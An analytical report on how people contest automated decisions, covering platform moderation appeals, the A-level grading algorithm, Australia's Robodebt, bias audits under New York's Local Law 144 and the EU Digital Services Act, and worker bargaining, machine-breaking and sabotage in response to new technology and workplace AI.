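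The European Commission reported in early 2026 that users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own systems since 2024, and that platforms had reversed about 50 million, or 30%. Far fewer users go on to the independent bodies, which reviewed a little over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, finds for the user by default if a platform doesn't send it the disputed post, so some reversals may be due to missing posts more than bad moderation. Neither percentage covers wrong removals that nobody challenged.

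In the EU, someone whose holiday video is removed by an online platform has a clearer path to an outside reviewer than someone whose job application is rejected by a screening tool. The EU's platform rules cover all online platforms except those run by micro and small companies.

### Do appeals make decisions feel fairer?

Several experiments, mostly using imagined situations, have tested whether the chance to appeal makes people see an algorithm's decision as fairer. None of them measured threats, sabotage or any other conflict.

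In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (2020), Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios describe a large online experiment that compared several forms of appeal against social media moderation decisions with no appeal at all. No form of appeal made the decision seem fairer or more trustworthy, or made people feel more in control. The written appeals help explain why. Many participants contested the particular decision, but others objected to automated moderation, inconsistent moderation or moderation itself, which no reviewer of a single post can resolve.

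Mireia Yurrita and colleagues found more encouraging results in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023). They asked 267 participants to judge a loan decision and varied whether the process included an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest the result. The chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer, and the explanation made people feel better informed. Human oversight made no detectable difference, which suggests that telling people a human is "in the loop" may not reassure them.

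The two studies needn't contradict each other. Participants in the loan study judged a process from a description, while those in the Facebook study had years of experience with a company many of them distrusted. A new appeal process at an agency that people already distrust may therefore improve the agency's reputation less than the loan experiment implies.

People care who reviews their appeal. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Henrietta Lyons and colleagues asked people to choose repeatedly between review processes that differed in who reviewed the decision, whether people could take part and how long the review took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to participate and a quick answer. They rated human review with participation as the fairest, partly because they thought it gave them the best chance of winning. Yurrita's group returned to the question in 2025 with 21 interviews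 and an experiment on 223 people, set in the automated enforcement of public policy. They varied the decision-maker, the type of model and the source of its data, and only the decision-maker affected how able, well-meaning and honest the process seemed to people.

Winning may matter more than any of this. Ruotong Wang, Maxwell Harper and Haiyi Zhu reported in 2020 that people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and that this effect was larger than the effect of being told the algorithm was biased against certain groups. In the arithmetic above, 1,050 of the 1,450 people who appeal lose. An experiment to test whether appeals calm people would have to put real money at stake, follow the people who lost for months, and record what they did.

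### The A-level algorithm

In 2020 the British government cancelled school exams because of Covid-19. A-levels largely decide who gets into university, so England's exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to predict each pupil's grade and to rank the pupils in each subject. A statistical model then assigned grades using the ranking and the school's results in earlier years. If one pupil at a school usually failed maths, the lowest-ranked pupil was likely to fail, however well she knew the subject. Very small classes kept their teachers' predictions, which favoured private schools. When pupils received their results on 13 August, the model had lowered about 39% of the teachers' grades, some 280,000.

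Two days earlier the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had promised that pupils could appeal using their results in mock exams, the practice tests that schools hold in winter. Ofqual published the conditions on Saturday 15 August and withdrew them the same evening. Pupils were already demonstrating in London, and more gathered over the weekend. On Monday the government gave every pupil the teacher's grade if it was higher than the model's.

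Protest got the grades overturned in four days, which appeals could hardly have done. Schools would have had to file for tens or hundreds of thousands of pupils in the few weeks before universities filled their places, and mock exams varied from school to school. The main fault was also in the design, which tied each pupil's grade to the past results of other pupils. But other events added to the pressure, as Scotland had abandoned its own adjustments on 11 August, MPs from the governing party were complaining, and students were preparing court cases.

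The case fits awkwardly with the argument about closure. The authorities opened a route and closed it within hours, leaving hundreds of thousands of families with an urgent grievance, yet the reaction was lawful protest, which quickly succeeded. A slower government might have provoked something worse, but nobody can know that from one weekend.

### Robodebt

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, appeals worked for individuals but changed nothing else. Welfare payments depended on fortnightly earnings, but the welfare department took each person's annual earnings from the tax office, spread them evenly over the year and treated the average as their actual fortnightly earnings.

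Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaged over the whole year, her earnings come to A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while claiming. The department asked people in this position to prove otherwise, often with payslips from years before, and demanded repayment if they couldn't.

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. He reached the same conclusion in several other cases that year. The department accepted the rulings, which avoided review by a higher tribunal or court, and kept using averages for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so advisers to later claimants could not cite them. The government did not renew Carney's appointment when it ended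 that year.

Litigation also nearly failed to stop Australia's Robodebt scheme. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019 with help from Victoria Legal Aid, the department cancelled the debt. Legal Aid then brought a second case for Deanna Amato, and in November the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. By then the government had raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against roughly 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

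The department had a strong incentive to settle with people who challenged it and keep collecting from everyone else. Publishing the decisions would have removed that choice, as would a rule requiring agencies to either appeal an adverse ruling or apply it to everyone in the same position.

The commission also heard from two mothers whose sons died by suicide after receiving debt notices. A government that judged the scheme only by threats against its officials would have missed the worst of the damage.

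### Why intermediaries matter

Few people can complete an appeal alone, particularly if they came to the agency because of illness or poverty. In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (2024), Naveena Karusala and colleagues studied people seeking land titles in rural India and affordable housing in American cities. In both places, people faced high barriers to contesting decisions and depended on lawyers and charity staff to get past them. Besides filling in forms, these helpers explained letters, followed up with offices and supported people for months.

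Intermediaries also see patterns that a single appellant can't. A driver whose account Uber had blocked might have blamed bad luck, but the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, submitted complaints from 171 drivers to the French regulator, which led to the Dutch investigation. Because Victoria Legal Aid had more than one client, it could bring Amato's case after the department ended Masterton's by dropping its claim against her.

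An adviser may also calm a dispute. Someone with no case may find that easier to accept from her own lawyer than from the agency, and an adviser can tell an angry client about the next lawful step. Researchers have tested this far less than the wording of explanations. Relying on advisers also carries a risk, because organisations with little money choose cases they can win, and a person they turn away has no route left.

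Agencies can make intermediaries more useful at modest cost by sending a copy of each refusal letter to an adviser the claimant has named, letting organisations file one appeal for many people, and publishing the reasons for reversals. Funding intermediaries is harder, because advisers who rely on the agency they are challenging can lose their budget after winning appeals. The money should therefore come from a separate body, such as a legal aid fund or the courts.

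## Audits and the duty to act on them

An appeal tribunal hears one case at a time, while an auditor can examine thousands of a system's decisions together, including those nobody challenged. Audits therefore suit faults that affect many people. But exposing such a fault isn't enough. Australia's welfare department continued Robodebt after losing at the tribunal, and an audit that finds a system harms people can fail in the same way if the owner is free to keep using it.

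### What an audit can settle

An auditor compares a system with a standard that somebody chose beforehand. To check whether a fraud model is as accurate as its vendor claims, she takes a sample of cases, works out the right answers independently and counts the model's mistakes. To find out whom it harms, she also needs to know which group each person belongs to.

An auditor can't settle whether an agency should use a system at all. Proof that a station's face recognition cameras are equally accurate for every ethnic group wouldn't address a commuter's objection to being scanned. An audit can also test for the wrong thing. A hiring tool that chose applicants by lottery would, over time, select men and women at equal rates and pass a test for bias, but it would be useless for identifying the best applicants.

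### One tool, several results

In US employment law, a selection method has a disparate impact if it disproportionately turns away members of one group, even if nobody intended that. Regulators have used a rule of thumb to spot it, the four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the impact ratio. A ratio below 0.8 calls for a closer look, though it doesn't prove discrimination.

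Suppose a tool selects 30 of 100 applicants from group A and 45 of 100 from group B. The ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.45, or 0.67, so the tool fails. An auditor can change that result without changing any decision the tool made:

| What the auditor counts | Group A | Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A against group B | 30 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Group A against all applicants | 30 of 100 | 75 of 200 | 0.80 |
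| Data pooled with an employer that selected 200 of 400 from each group | 230 of 500 | 245 of 500 | 0.94 |
| 50 more applicants of unknown group, all really from A and all rejected | 30 of 150 | 45 of 100 | 0.44 |
| The same 50, all from A and all selected | 80 of 150 | 45 of 100 | 1.19 |

The auditor's choice of cut-off also affects the result. Suppose 48 applicants from group A and 52 from group B score above the median, which gives a ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, six of whom come from group A, the ratio among interviewees is 0.43.

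Auditors face all these choices in practice. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed 116 audits published under Local Law 144, New York City's law on hiring software. In 54% of them at least one ratio was above 1, which can't happen if the auditor compares every group with the most successful one. The city's rules let employers that use the same tool pool their data, and require auditors to assess scoring tools by the median score, whatever cut-off an employer uses. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. On the extreme assumption that all these applicants belonged to the group in question and the tool had rejected them, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure was 28% if they were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the other applicants.

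Some of these choices have good reasons. If an employer selects three of ten applicants from one group and five of ten from another, the ratio is 0.6, but samples this small show almost nothing, so a small employer may need pooled data. The rules should therefore fix the method before anyone sees the results, and auditors should publish the counts so that others can recalculate the ratios.

### Who orders it, who pays and who must respond

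Audit laws usually set a timetable, often once a year. The people affected can't ask for an audit when they notice a problem, and a vendor may change the tool a month after the auditor leaves. A law could let a union, or a tribunal that keeps seeing the same error, order an extra audit.

The company being audited normally picks and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news risks losing a client. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy on industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where auditors had been reporting pollution just under the legal limit when the true level was often higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution. Bias in an AI system is harder to measure than pollution, so checking the audits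 would be harder, but a regulator could still assign auditors at random and pay them from a central pool.

An auditor who sees only a tool's inputs and outputs can calculate selection rates, but to find out why they differ, she may need the model, its training data or the employer's cut-off scores. An employer that rents its software may not have all of these. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts about Local Law 144. Some said that vendors resisted sharing data or that non-disclosure agreements blocked access. Vendors can invoke trade secrets against an auditor, much as Idaho's attorneys did against the lawyer for disabled residents. A city may have no power over a distant vendor, but it could forbid local employers to use a tool whose vendor refuses access.

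Somebody then has to act on the audit result. The weakest rule lets the company publish a bad ratio and keep using the tool. A stronger one gives a named official a deadline to repair the tool, justify it in writing or withdraw it, and to review the cases of people it has already rejected. The strongest requires the tool to be suspended until the owner shows that a repair works. Suspension would be dangerous for software that pays benefits, but easier to justify for software that refuses or flags people, because staff can make those decisions while the tool is off.

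### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary with impact ratios by race and sex, and tell applicants about the tool. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3 can publish it and keep using the tool.

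The law also covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, software meets this test if, for example, the employer gives its score more weight than any other factor. The law may therefore cover only one of two employers using identical software, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Nobody can tell how many of the other employers broke the law, because any of them may not have used a tool it covers. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their enquiries, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One had stopped using such tools for New York jobs, which might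 be a small success for the law.

Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports were below 0.8. Yet auditors in the companion interviews thought many tools on the market, if not most, broke the four-fifths rule. Some said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a strong reason not to publish, because a low ratio is useful evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, which may cost more than the fine. In the larger collection that Gerchick and colleagues analysed, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, though an audit that reports many ratios is more likely to include a low one.

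The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly in response to complaints. The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, examined its work from July 2023 to June 2025. In test calls to the city's helpline, 75% of complaints about hiring tools never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

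New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and a larger budget and staff. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decisions among his priorities. Stricter enforcement should produce more published audits, but Local Law 144 would still not require employers to act on them.

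That duty has to come from discrimination law, and federal enforcement of it is weakening. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on law, concluded that the federal guidelines containing the four-fifths rule rely on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which issued the guidelines with other agencies, planned to rescind parts of them and projected a final rule for November. The opinion lacks the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out, so workers can still sue. But the commission has decided to close investigations that rest only on disparate impact. New York, California, New Jersey and Illinois have recently written disparate impact liability into their own law, according to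 Allen and Timko's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*. A rejected applicant in New York can therefore still use a low ratio in a state claim.

### Platform audits in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires a response to audits. Services that at least about a tenth of the EU's population uses each month must undergo an annual audit of their compliance with the Act, including its rules on recommendations, advertising and children. If the auditor's opinion is not "positive", the report must recommend measures for complying and a timeframe, according to a provision quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023).

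| Design choice | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks and pays the auditor | Employer | Platform |
| Auditor's access | Whatever employer and vendor allow | Platform must provide relevant data and premises |
| What the public sees | Summary with impact ratios | Report without confidential parts, and the platform's response |
| Who must respond | Nobody | Platform, within a month, with measures or reasons for refusing them |
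| Does a bad result halt use? | No | No, but the European Commission can investigate and fine |

One weakness of these audits is that the auditors decide what counts as enough evidence. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. TikTok's auditors admitted that they could not get enough evidence about every change to its recommendation systems, and they reached a negative conclusion. YouTube's auditors reached a positive conclusion, writing that they had validated "with reasonable accuracy" how it separates adults from minors, but they published no accuracy figure. Meta's auditors treated a user's stated age as sufficient, although children can lie about it. The comparison covers only the public versions of the reports, so the missing evidence may be in confidential annexes. If it isn't, auditors who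 are candid about gaps give their clients worse results than auditors who gloss over them.

Solarova and colleagues recommend that auditors also run simulated accounts and record what the platform shows them. They cite research that found TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who only checked that TikTok offers explanations would have missed these false ones.

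More services now face these audits. The Commission added ChatGPT to its list as a very large search engine in August 2026, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*. The public can read the reports, but they are long, legalistic and hard to follow. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) describe a searchable library that their publication built to help people use the reports.

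### Evidence for challengers, or a shield

A superficial audit can make a company harder to challenge. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that said its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The published version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" although most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and another audit tested randomly generated scores instead of real ones. The required ratios also cover only race and sex, so they don't address an older or disabled applicant's claim that the software screened her out.

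Companies can also keep an audit private. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider a "privileged review" of their existing audits, done through lawyers so that the findings may stay out of court. This can do some good, since a company is more likely to look for faults if the findings won't be used against it. But challengers can't use the findings, so a regulator should accept a private review only in addition to a published audit.

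The Idaho plaintiffs had to sue before their experts could examine the state's formulas. A usable audit would give challengers much of the same evidence without a lawsuit. It would identify the version of the tool, publish the counts for each group and let an expert the challengers choose repeat the test. Old audits would also stay online. Some New York employers and auditors have overwritten theirs with new ones at the same address. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register a compliant audit with the enforcement agency before they start using a tool.

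Even with good evidence, an individual may not be able to win a lawsuit. One expert interviewed by Groves and colleagues thought published audits could support lawsuits, but another said a job seeker would face an impossible burden of proof. A law could ease that burden by requiring the employer to justify any tool with a ratio below 0.8.

Someone also has to check whether an audit's recommendations are carried out. In 2023 the State Comptroller's office made recommendations about how New York City's government uses AI. It returned in 2026 and found that the city had only partly carried them out (McDonough 2026, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*). Three years is slow, but without the follow-up few people outside the city government would have known.

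### Whether audits reduce conflict

None of these audit studies measured threats, sabotage or even anger. The researchers counted reports, checked methods and interviewed auditors. Any claim that audits prevent violence or sabotage therefore rests on expectations about how people would react.

New York's audits probably calmed few applicants, because even trained students usually failed to find them. An audit that applicants never see could still prevent anger if it led the employer to replace a biased tool before the tool rejected more people.

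An audit that people see could make the formal route more or less attractive to an objector. In the choice model above, an audit that gave her evidence and raised her chance of success from 5% to 20% would make the formal route a better choice than disruption. If the company instead used the audit to defend itself and cut her chance to 2%, the route would be worth −3, less than staying at home.

Publishing proof of harm and then changing nothing may be the most dangerous course. Once an audit is public, people can no longer blame a bad decision on the system owner's ignorance, so the frustration effect may follow. Researchers could test this by counting threats and vandalism before and after critical audits, and comparing owners who changed their systems with owners who didn't. Welfare agencies and police forces would be better subjects than employers, because the people they affect know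 whom to blame and are more likely to hear about the audit.

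## Bargaining over machines and AI at work

Employees can bargain over a system they dislike and strike if bargaining fails, because their employer still needs their labour. Most benefits claimants and job applicants have no such power. A lawful strike is legitimate pressure, however much it costs the employer, because unlike sabotage it withdraws labour without harming people or property. Early nineteenth-century England is an obvious test of whether bargaining can replace sabotage, since workers there broke machines while the Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 made it a crime to organise a strike for higher wages.

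### The Luddites and Parliament

Framework knitters in Nottinghamshire made stockings for merchants called hosiers, at piece rates and mostly on rented frames. Around 1810 trade slumped, food prices rose and piece rates fell. Some hosiers also began selling cheap stockings cut from flat cloth, which less skilled workers could knit on wide frames. Randall (2006), in *‘Engines of Mischief’*, points out that knitters had long accepted the wide frame for other goods and objected only to this use of it.

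Early in 1811 knitters in the village of Arnold removed wires from the frames they objected to, which stopped the machines without lasting damage. The hosiers would not compromise, and on 11 March a crowd broke fifty frames. Two weeks later hosiers met and recommended that the whole trade pay the old prices, and the agreement seems to have held through the summer. When it broke down, attacks resumed in the name of a mythical Ned Ludd. The attacks eased after the hosiers made new offers that winter, but returned when many hosiers ignored the offers.

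Bargaining calmed the dispute twice, but the hosiers made both offers after attacks, so knitters could also conclude that breaking frames worked. Neither agreement bound hosiers who hadn't signed it, so they could undercut those who had.

*The machine breakers* (Hobsbawm, 1952) called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters scattered across dozens of villages had no strike fund and could not keep others from taking their work, but nobody could work on a broken frame. In 1814 Nottingham's town clerk reported that knitters were striking against one firm whose workers mostly owned their frames, so they could hurt it by stopping work. He thought destroying frames was perhaps the most effective tactic against hosiers who owned them. Hobsbawm judged that such riots worked at least as well as any other means these workers had. After weavers rioted in the west of England in 1726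 and 1727, the government encouraged a petition, and Parliament approved an agreement that gave the weavers most of what they wanted.

In 1812 Parliament responded differently, and by early March it had made frame-breaking punishable by death. With troops in the villages, the knitters turned to petitioning and collected more than 10,000 signatures within days. The Commons passed a weakened bill to regulate the trade, but the Lords rejected it in one afternoon on 24 July. Luddite Bicentenary's *24th July 1812* (2012) reproduces the debate. The Earl of Lauderdale, who moved the rejection, argued that a minimum wage would leave knitters with no work at all when trade was slack. In March he had signed a protest, recorded in Hansard, against hanging them for breaking frames. Lord Liverpool, the prime minister, thought commerce did best when legislators left it alone.

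This order of events does not fit the claim about closure well. Most attacks had stopped before the petition, and frame-breaking did not return on its earlier scale after the Lords closed the lawful route. Yorkshire fits the claim better. The croppers, who finished woollen cloth by hand, had lost their legal protections in 1809, and Randall finds their threats more coercive than those in Nottinghamshire, where knitters still hoped for agreement. Some croppers turned to murder. But they also faced a machine that would abolish their trade and mill owners who had fortified their buildings, so closure was only one of several differences between the two regions.

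### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

In August 1830 farm labourers in Kent began a wave of riots that spread across 45 counties. Often acting in the name of an imaginary Captain Swing, rioters burned property, attacked local authorities and destroyed the threshing machines that had taken much of their winter work. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) used newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to locate the machines. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a threshing machine and 13.6% of those without. Part of this gap exists because rioters could attack threshing machines only in parishes that had them, and they attacked 514 in the second half of 1830 alone.

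The simple comparison has other problems, since farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type to predict where farmers adopted machines. Early machines could profitably thresh only wheat, which English farmers grew more on light soils than on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots after 1830, but not before. By this method, each extra machine caused an estimated 6.5 riots, compared with fewer than 0.4 in the simple comparison. The average parish had only 0.3 riots, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. Caprettini and Voth attribute part of the difference between the two estimates to machines missing from their data, since only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines had an advertisement for one.

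The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in parishes closer to manufacturing towns, where labourers could find other work, an option Hirschman would have called exit. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which poor families kept animals. The study didn't measure access to courts or hearings, but its results suggest that a realistic prospect of another job may do more to prevent sabotage than a chance to object.

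Violence may also have worked. According to Hobsbawm, the labourers soon lost their wage gains, but threshing machines did not return on anything like the old scale. Caprettini and Voth (2017) reported in a working paper that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in areas where the riots took place, though the abstract of the published article, which has the same title, omits this finding. The effect is hard to measure because some farmers were reluctant to use the machines and had left them out for the crowds to break.

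### Why machine-breaking faded

Lawful bargaining came too late to have ended either wave. By the end of April 1812 attacks on machines had largely stopped in all three Luddite regions, but Parliament did not repeal the Combination Acts until 1824. Repression fits the timing much better. Randall cites an estimate that about 35,000 soldiers were available to put down the disorder, and the authorities also used spies, mass arrests and, in January 1813, mass hangings. Economic recovery can't explain the first halt, because the government did not withdraw the trade restrictions that had closed the American market until June 1812. Recovery may help explain why the attacks didn't return in force.

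The Swing riots broke out six years after repeal. The army put them down and the courts passed 252 death sentences, of which 19 ended in hanging, according to Naomi Clifford. In 1834 the authorities transported six Dorset labourers to Australia for what amounted to forming a union, so the new legal right gave farm workers little protection. British unions gained secure protection only in the 1870s, some forty years after large-scale machine-breaking ended. Bargaining may have helped prevent its return, but Hobsbawm also credits the fact that employers usually installed machines in good times, when few people objected. By the next slump new workers were running the machines, and the old ones had lost their leverage.

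American labour history supports the claim better. Until the 1930s employers could refuse to deal with a union, and strikes for recognition often turned violent. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 let workers vote for a union and required employers to bargain with one that won. Philip Taft and Philip Ross (1969) found that recognition was the most common cause of violent strikes and gave the Act much of the credit for their decline. Paul Lipold and Larry Isaac later counted more than 1,100 deaths in American labour disputes between 1870 and 1970, with few after the 1930s. Most of the dead were strikers and their supporters, so the new procedure mainly reduced killing by police, soldiers and company guards. Full employment during the Second World War and a Senate investigation of companies' private armies probably helped too.

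### Grievance arbitration and unofficial strikes

Most American union contracts since the 1940s have included a grievance procedure. A worker's complaint goes to a supervisor, then to higher managers, and finally to an outside arbitrator whose ruling binds both sides. In return, the union usually promises not to strike until the contract expires. Wildcat strikes, which break this promise, therefore show how far workers accept the procedure as a substitute for striking.

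Coal miners had binding arbitration, yet they staged thousands of wildcat strikes in the 1970s. Jeanne Brett and Stephen Goldberg compared mines with many wildcats and mines with few, and traced much of the difference to how local managers and union officers handled complaints. Miners in the strike-prone pits thought disputes were rarely settled at the mine and that striking brought results. In later trials by Goldberg and Brett, mediators settled most grievances before they reached an arbitrator. In American tyre factories, James Kuhn found that small groups of workers used brief stoppages and slowdowns to improve their bargaining position while their grievances were pending.

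Using a grievance procedure can also hurt an employee's career. David Lewin and Richard Peterson found that employees who had filed grievances received worse performance ratings and fewer promotions after their cases closed than those who hadn't filed, and were more likely to leave. A warehouse worker who challenges an algorithm's productivity score would need protection from the manager who reads that score.

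Alexandre Mas, an economist, studied how New Jersey police performed after pay disputes in which an arbitrator had to choose either the union's or the town's final offer. After police lost, arrest rates fell and reported crime rose compared with places where they had won, and performance dropped more the further the award fell short of the union's demand. Slowing down is not sabotage, but a binding ruling from a neutral arbitrator had not reconciled the officers to losing. The comparison doesn't show how they would have behaved without arbitration.

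### What codetermination changes

Codetermination gives employees a formal share in running a company, through seats on its board or through a works council, an elected body that represents staff in a workplace. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022) reviews the evidence. Studies of individual firms mostly find no effect, or a small positive one, on wages, job security and productivity. The paper also compares countries before and after codetermination reforms between the 1960s and the 2010s, and finds no change in economic performance or the quality of industrial relations.

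They offer three explanations: the laws give workers little real authority, the countries that pass them already have a habit of informal consultation, and strong unions may leave little for codetermination to add. In related research on Finland, interviews and surveys suggested that worker representatives helped information flow but did not shift power. If codetermination calms disputes, it probably does so in ways these measures don't capture.

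Giving workers board seats did not stop investment in Germany, either. Jäger, Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied a 1994 German reform that ended the requirement for newly formed stock corporations to give workers a third of the board seats. Firms that kept worker directors invested more in capital than those without them.

### What workers can block, delay or only discuss

German works councils have some of the firmest legal rights over workplace AI. An employer needs the council's agreement before introducing any technical system capable of monitoring employees' behaviour or performance, even if it doesn't intend to monitor them. Much workplace AI logs who did what, so it falls under this rule. If the two sides disagree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. A council can therefore delay such a system and win conditions on it, but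 can't be sure of stopping it.

For other AI plans, the employer only has to inform and consult the works council, which since 2021 can bring in an expert at the employer's cost. If AI leads to large job cuts, the council can force a compensation plan, but it can't prevent the cuts or call a strike. In January 2024 a Hamburg court ruled that one council couldn't stop staff from using ChatGPT through their own accounts in a browser, because the employer received none of the data. Fewer than half of private-sector employees in Germany have a works council.

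Hollywood's writers won their AI rules in 2023 after a 148-day strike (Screen Daily). A studio can't require a writer to use AI or count AI text as source material that reduces the writer's pay or credit. The writers' union says its new contract keeps these rules and also requires a studio to notify the union if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system (WGA, 2026). The union can then ask to discuss the licence and any payment. Members approved the contract in April by 90.38%, but only 4,738 voted, compared with about 9,000 in 2023. The contract runs until May 2030, although the technology changes every few months.

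Actors' 2023 contract gave them the right to refuse a digital replica of themselves and to be paid for one, according to their union, SAG-AFTRA (2023). In 2026 the harder issue was synthetic performers, characters generated entirely by AI that copy no particular actor. The union and the studios settled without a strike after talks that ran from 9 February to 2 May (AMPTP, *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review*, 2026). TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reports that producers do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. According to RedShark News (2026), an arbitration clause backs this up, and the union expects only a few exceptions. Much will depend on whether an arbitrator counts saving money as added value.

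Dockworkers on the American Atlantic and Gulf coasts have the strongest veto of these groups. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, struck for three days in October 2024 and reached a six-year contract the following January. The contract bans fully automated terminals and requires the two sides to agree on staffing before employers bring in semi-automated equipment. West Coast dockworkers instead let employers mechanise freely in 1960, in return for a fund of about $29 million for early retirement and guaranteed earnings.

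| Workers | Can block | Can delay or challenge | Can only discuss |
|---|---|---|---|
| German works councils | Nothing for certain | Systems able to monitor staff | Most other AI plans, and whether to cut jobs |
| Hollywood writers | A demand that they use AI | Breaches of the AI rules | Licences to train AI on their scripts |
| Hollywood actors | Replicas of themselves | Synthetic performers in human roles | Studios' wider use of AI |
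| Atlantic and Gulf dockworkers | Fully automated terminals | Semi-automated equipment | — |

All of these rights belong to people who have a job and a representative. A graduate who can't get hired by a studio because software does the junior work has no standing under any of these agreements.

### Robots at Hyundai

In June 2026 Hyundai's workers in South Korea voted by 92% to authorise a strike and demanded a veto over robots in the company's factories (Stan, 2026, *Hyundai robot strike*). Hyundai plans to use Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics. It replied that the first Atlas robots would go to its American plant in 2028 and that the union's current demands were about pay and conditions (Darth Sahara, 2026, on the Russian technology site iXBT).

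The union then struck for a total of 60 hours, including its first full-day strike in ten years. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) puts the losses at about 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won in sales. Lee's *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (2026) reports that Hyundai estimated them at more than 1 trillion won. The tentative agreement of 25 August raised monthly base pay by 100,000 won and added bonuses. The two sides also agreed to share information about new technology projects, which gives the union far less power than a veto would.

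Workers worried about robots may reasonably prefer higher pay now to a veto over machines that are two years away. But Hobsbawm's point about timing also applies to them. They had leverage in 2026 because Hyundai needed them to build cars, and that leverage will shrink once the company can build cars without them.

### Evidence on sabotage at work

Unlike strikes, which governments count, sabotage at work goes largely uncounted because employers often keep it quiet, those responsible hide it, and a sabotaged machine can look like a faulty one. In a 2002 study of first-person accounts of sabotage, Maureen Ambrose, Mark Seabright and Marshall Schminke found that a sense of injustice was the most common motive. Accounts from people who committed sabotage can't show how many others felt the same injustice and did nothing.

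Alan Krueger and Mas looked for damage in the product instead. They studied tyres from a Bridgestone/Firestone plant in Decatur, Illinois, where the company demanded concessions in 1994 and replaced workers who went on strike. Tyres made there during the dispute failed more often than tyres from other plants. Defects were most common around the time of the company's demands, and again when returning strikers worked beside their replacements. Krueger and Mas could not tell deliberate damage from carelessness or low morale, but their results show that a bitter dispute can make products dangerous even if nobody intends it.

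Surveys about AI are weaker still. In 2025 Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses, reported that 31% of employees admitted to sabotaging their employer's AI strategy. Its definition included refusing to use AI tools. Refusing may break an employer's instruction, but it doesn't damage anything, and under the Hollywood writers' contract it would be a right. A useful survey would ask separately about refusal, deliberately poor work, falsified data and damage to equipment, and compare workplaces that bargain over AI with similar ones that don't.

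## Local vetoes: nuclear waste, robotaxis and police surveillance

A union has leverage because the employer needs its members' labour. A town can have similar leverage over a company that needs its land or streets, but only if the law lets the town refuse. Most of the evidence on such refusals comes from disputes over nuclear waste. California offers a newer comparison between two AI technologies, because cities there could not keep out driverless taxis but could turn down police surveillance cameras.

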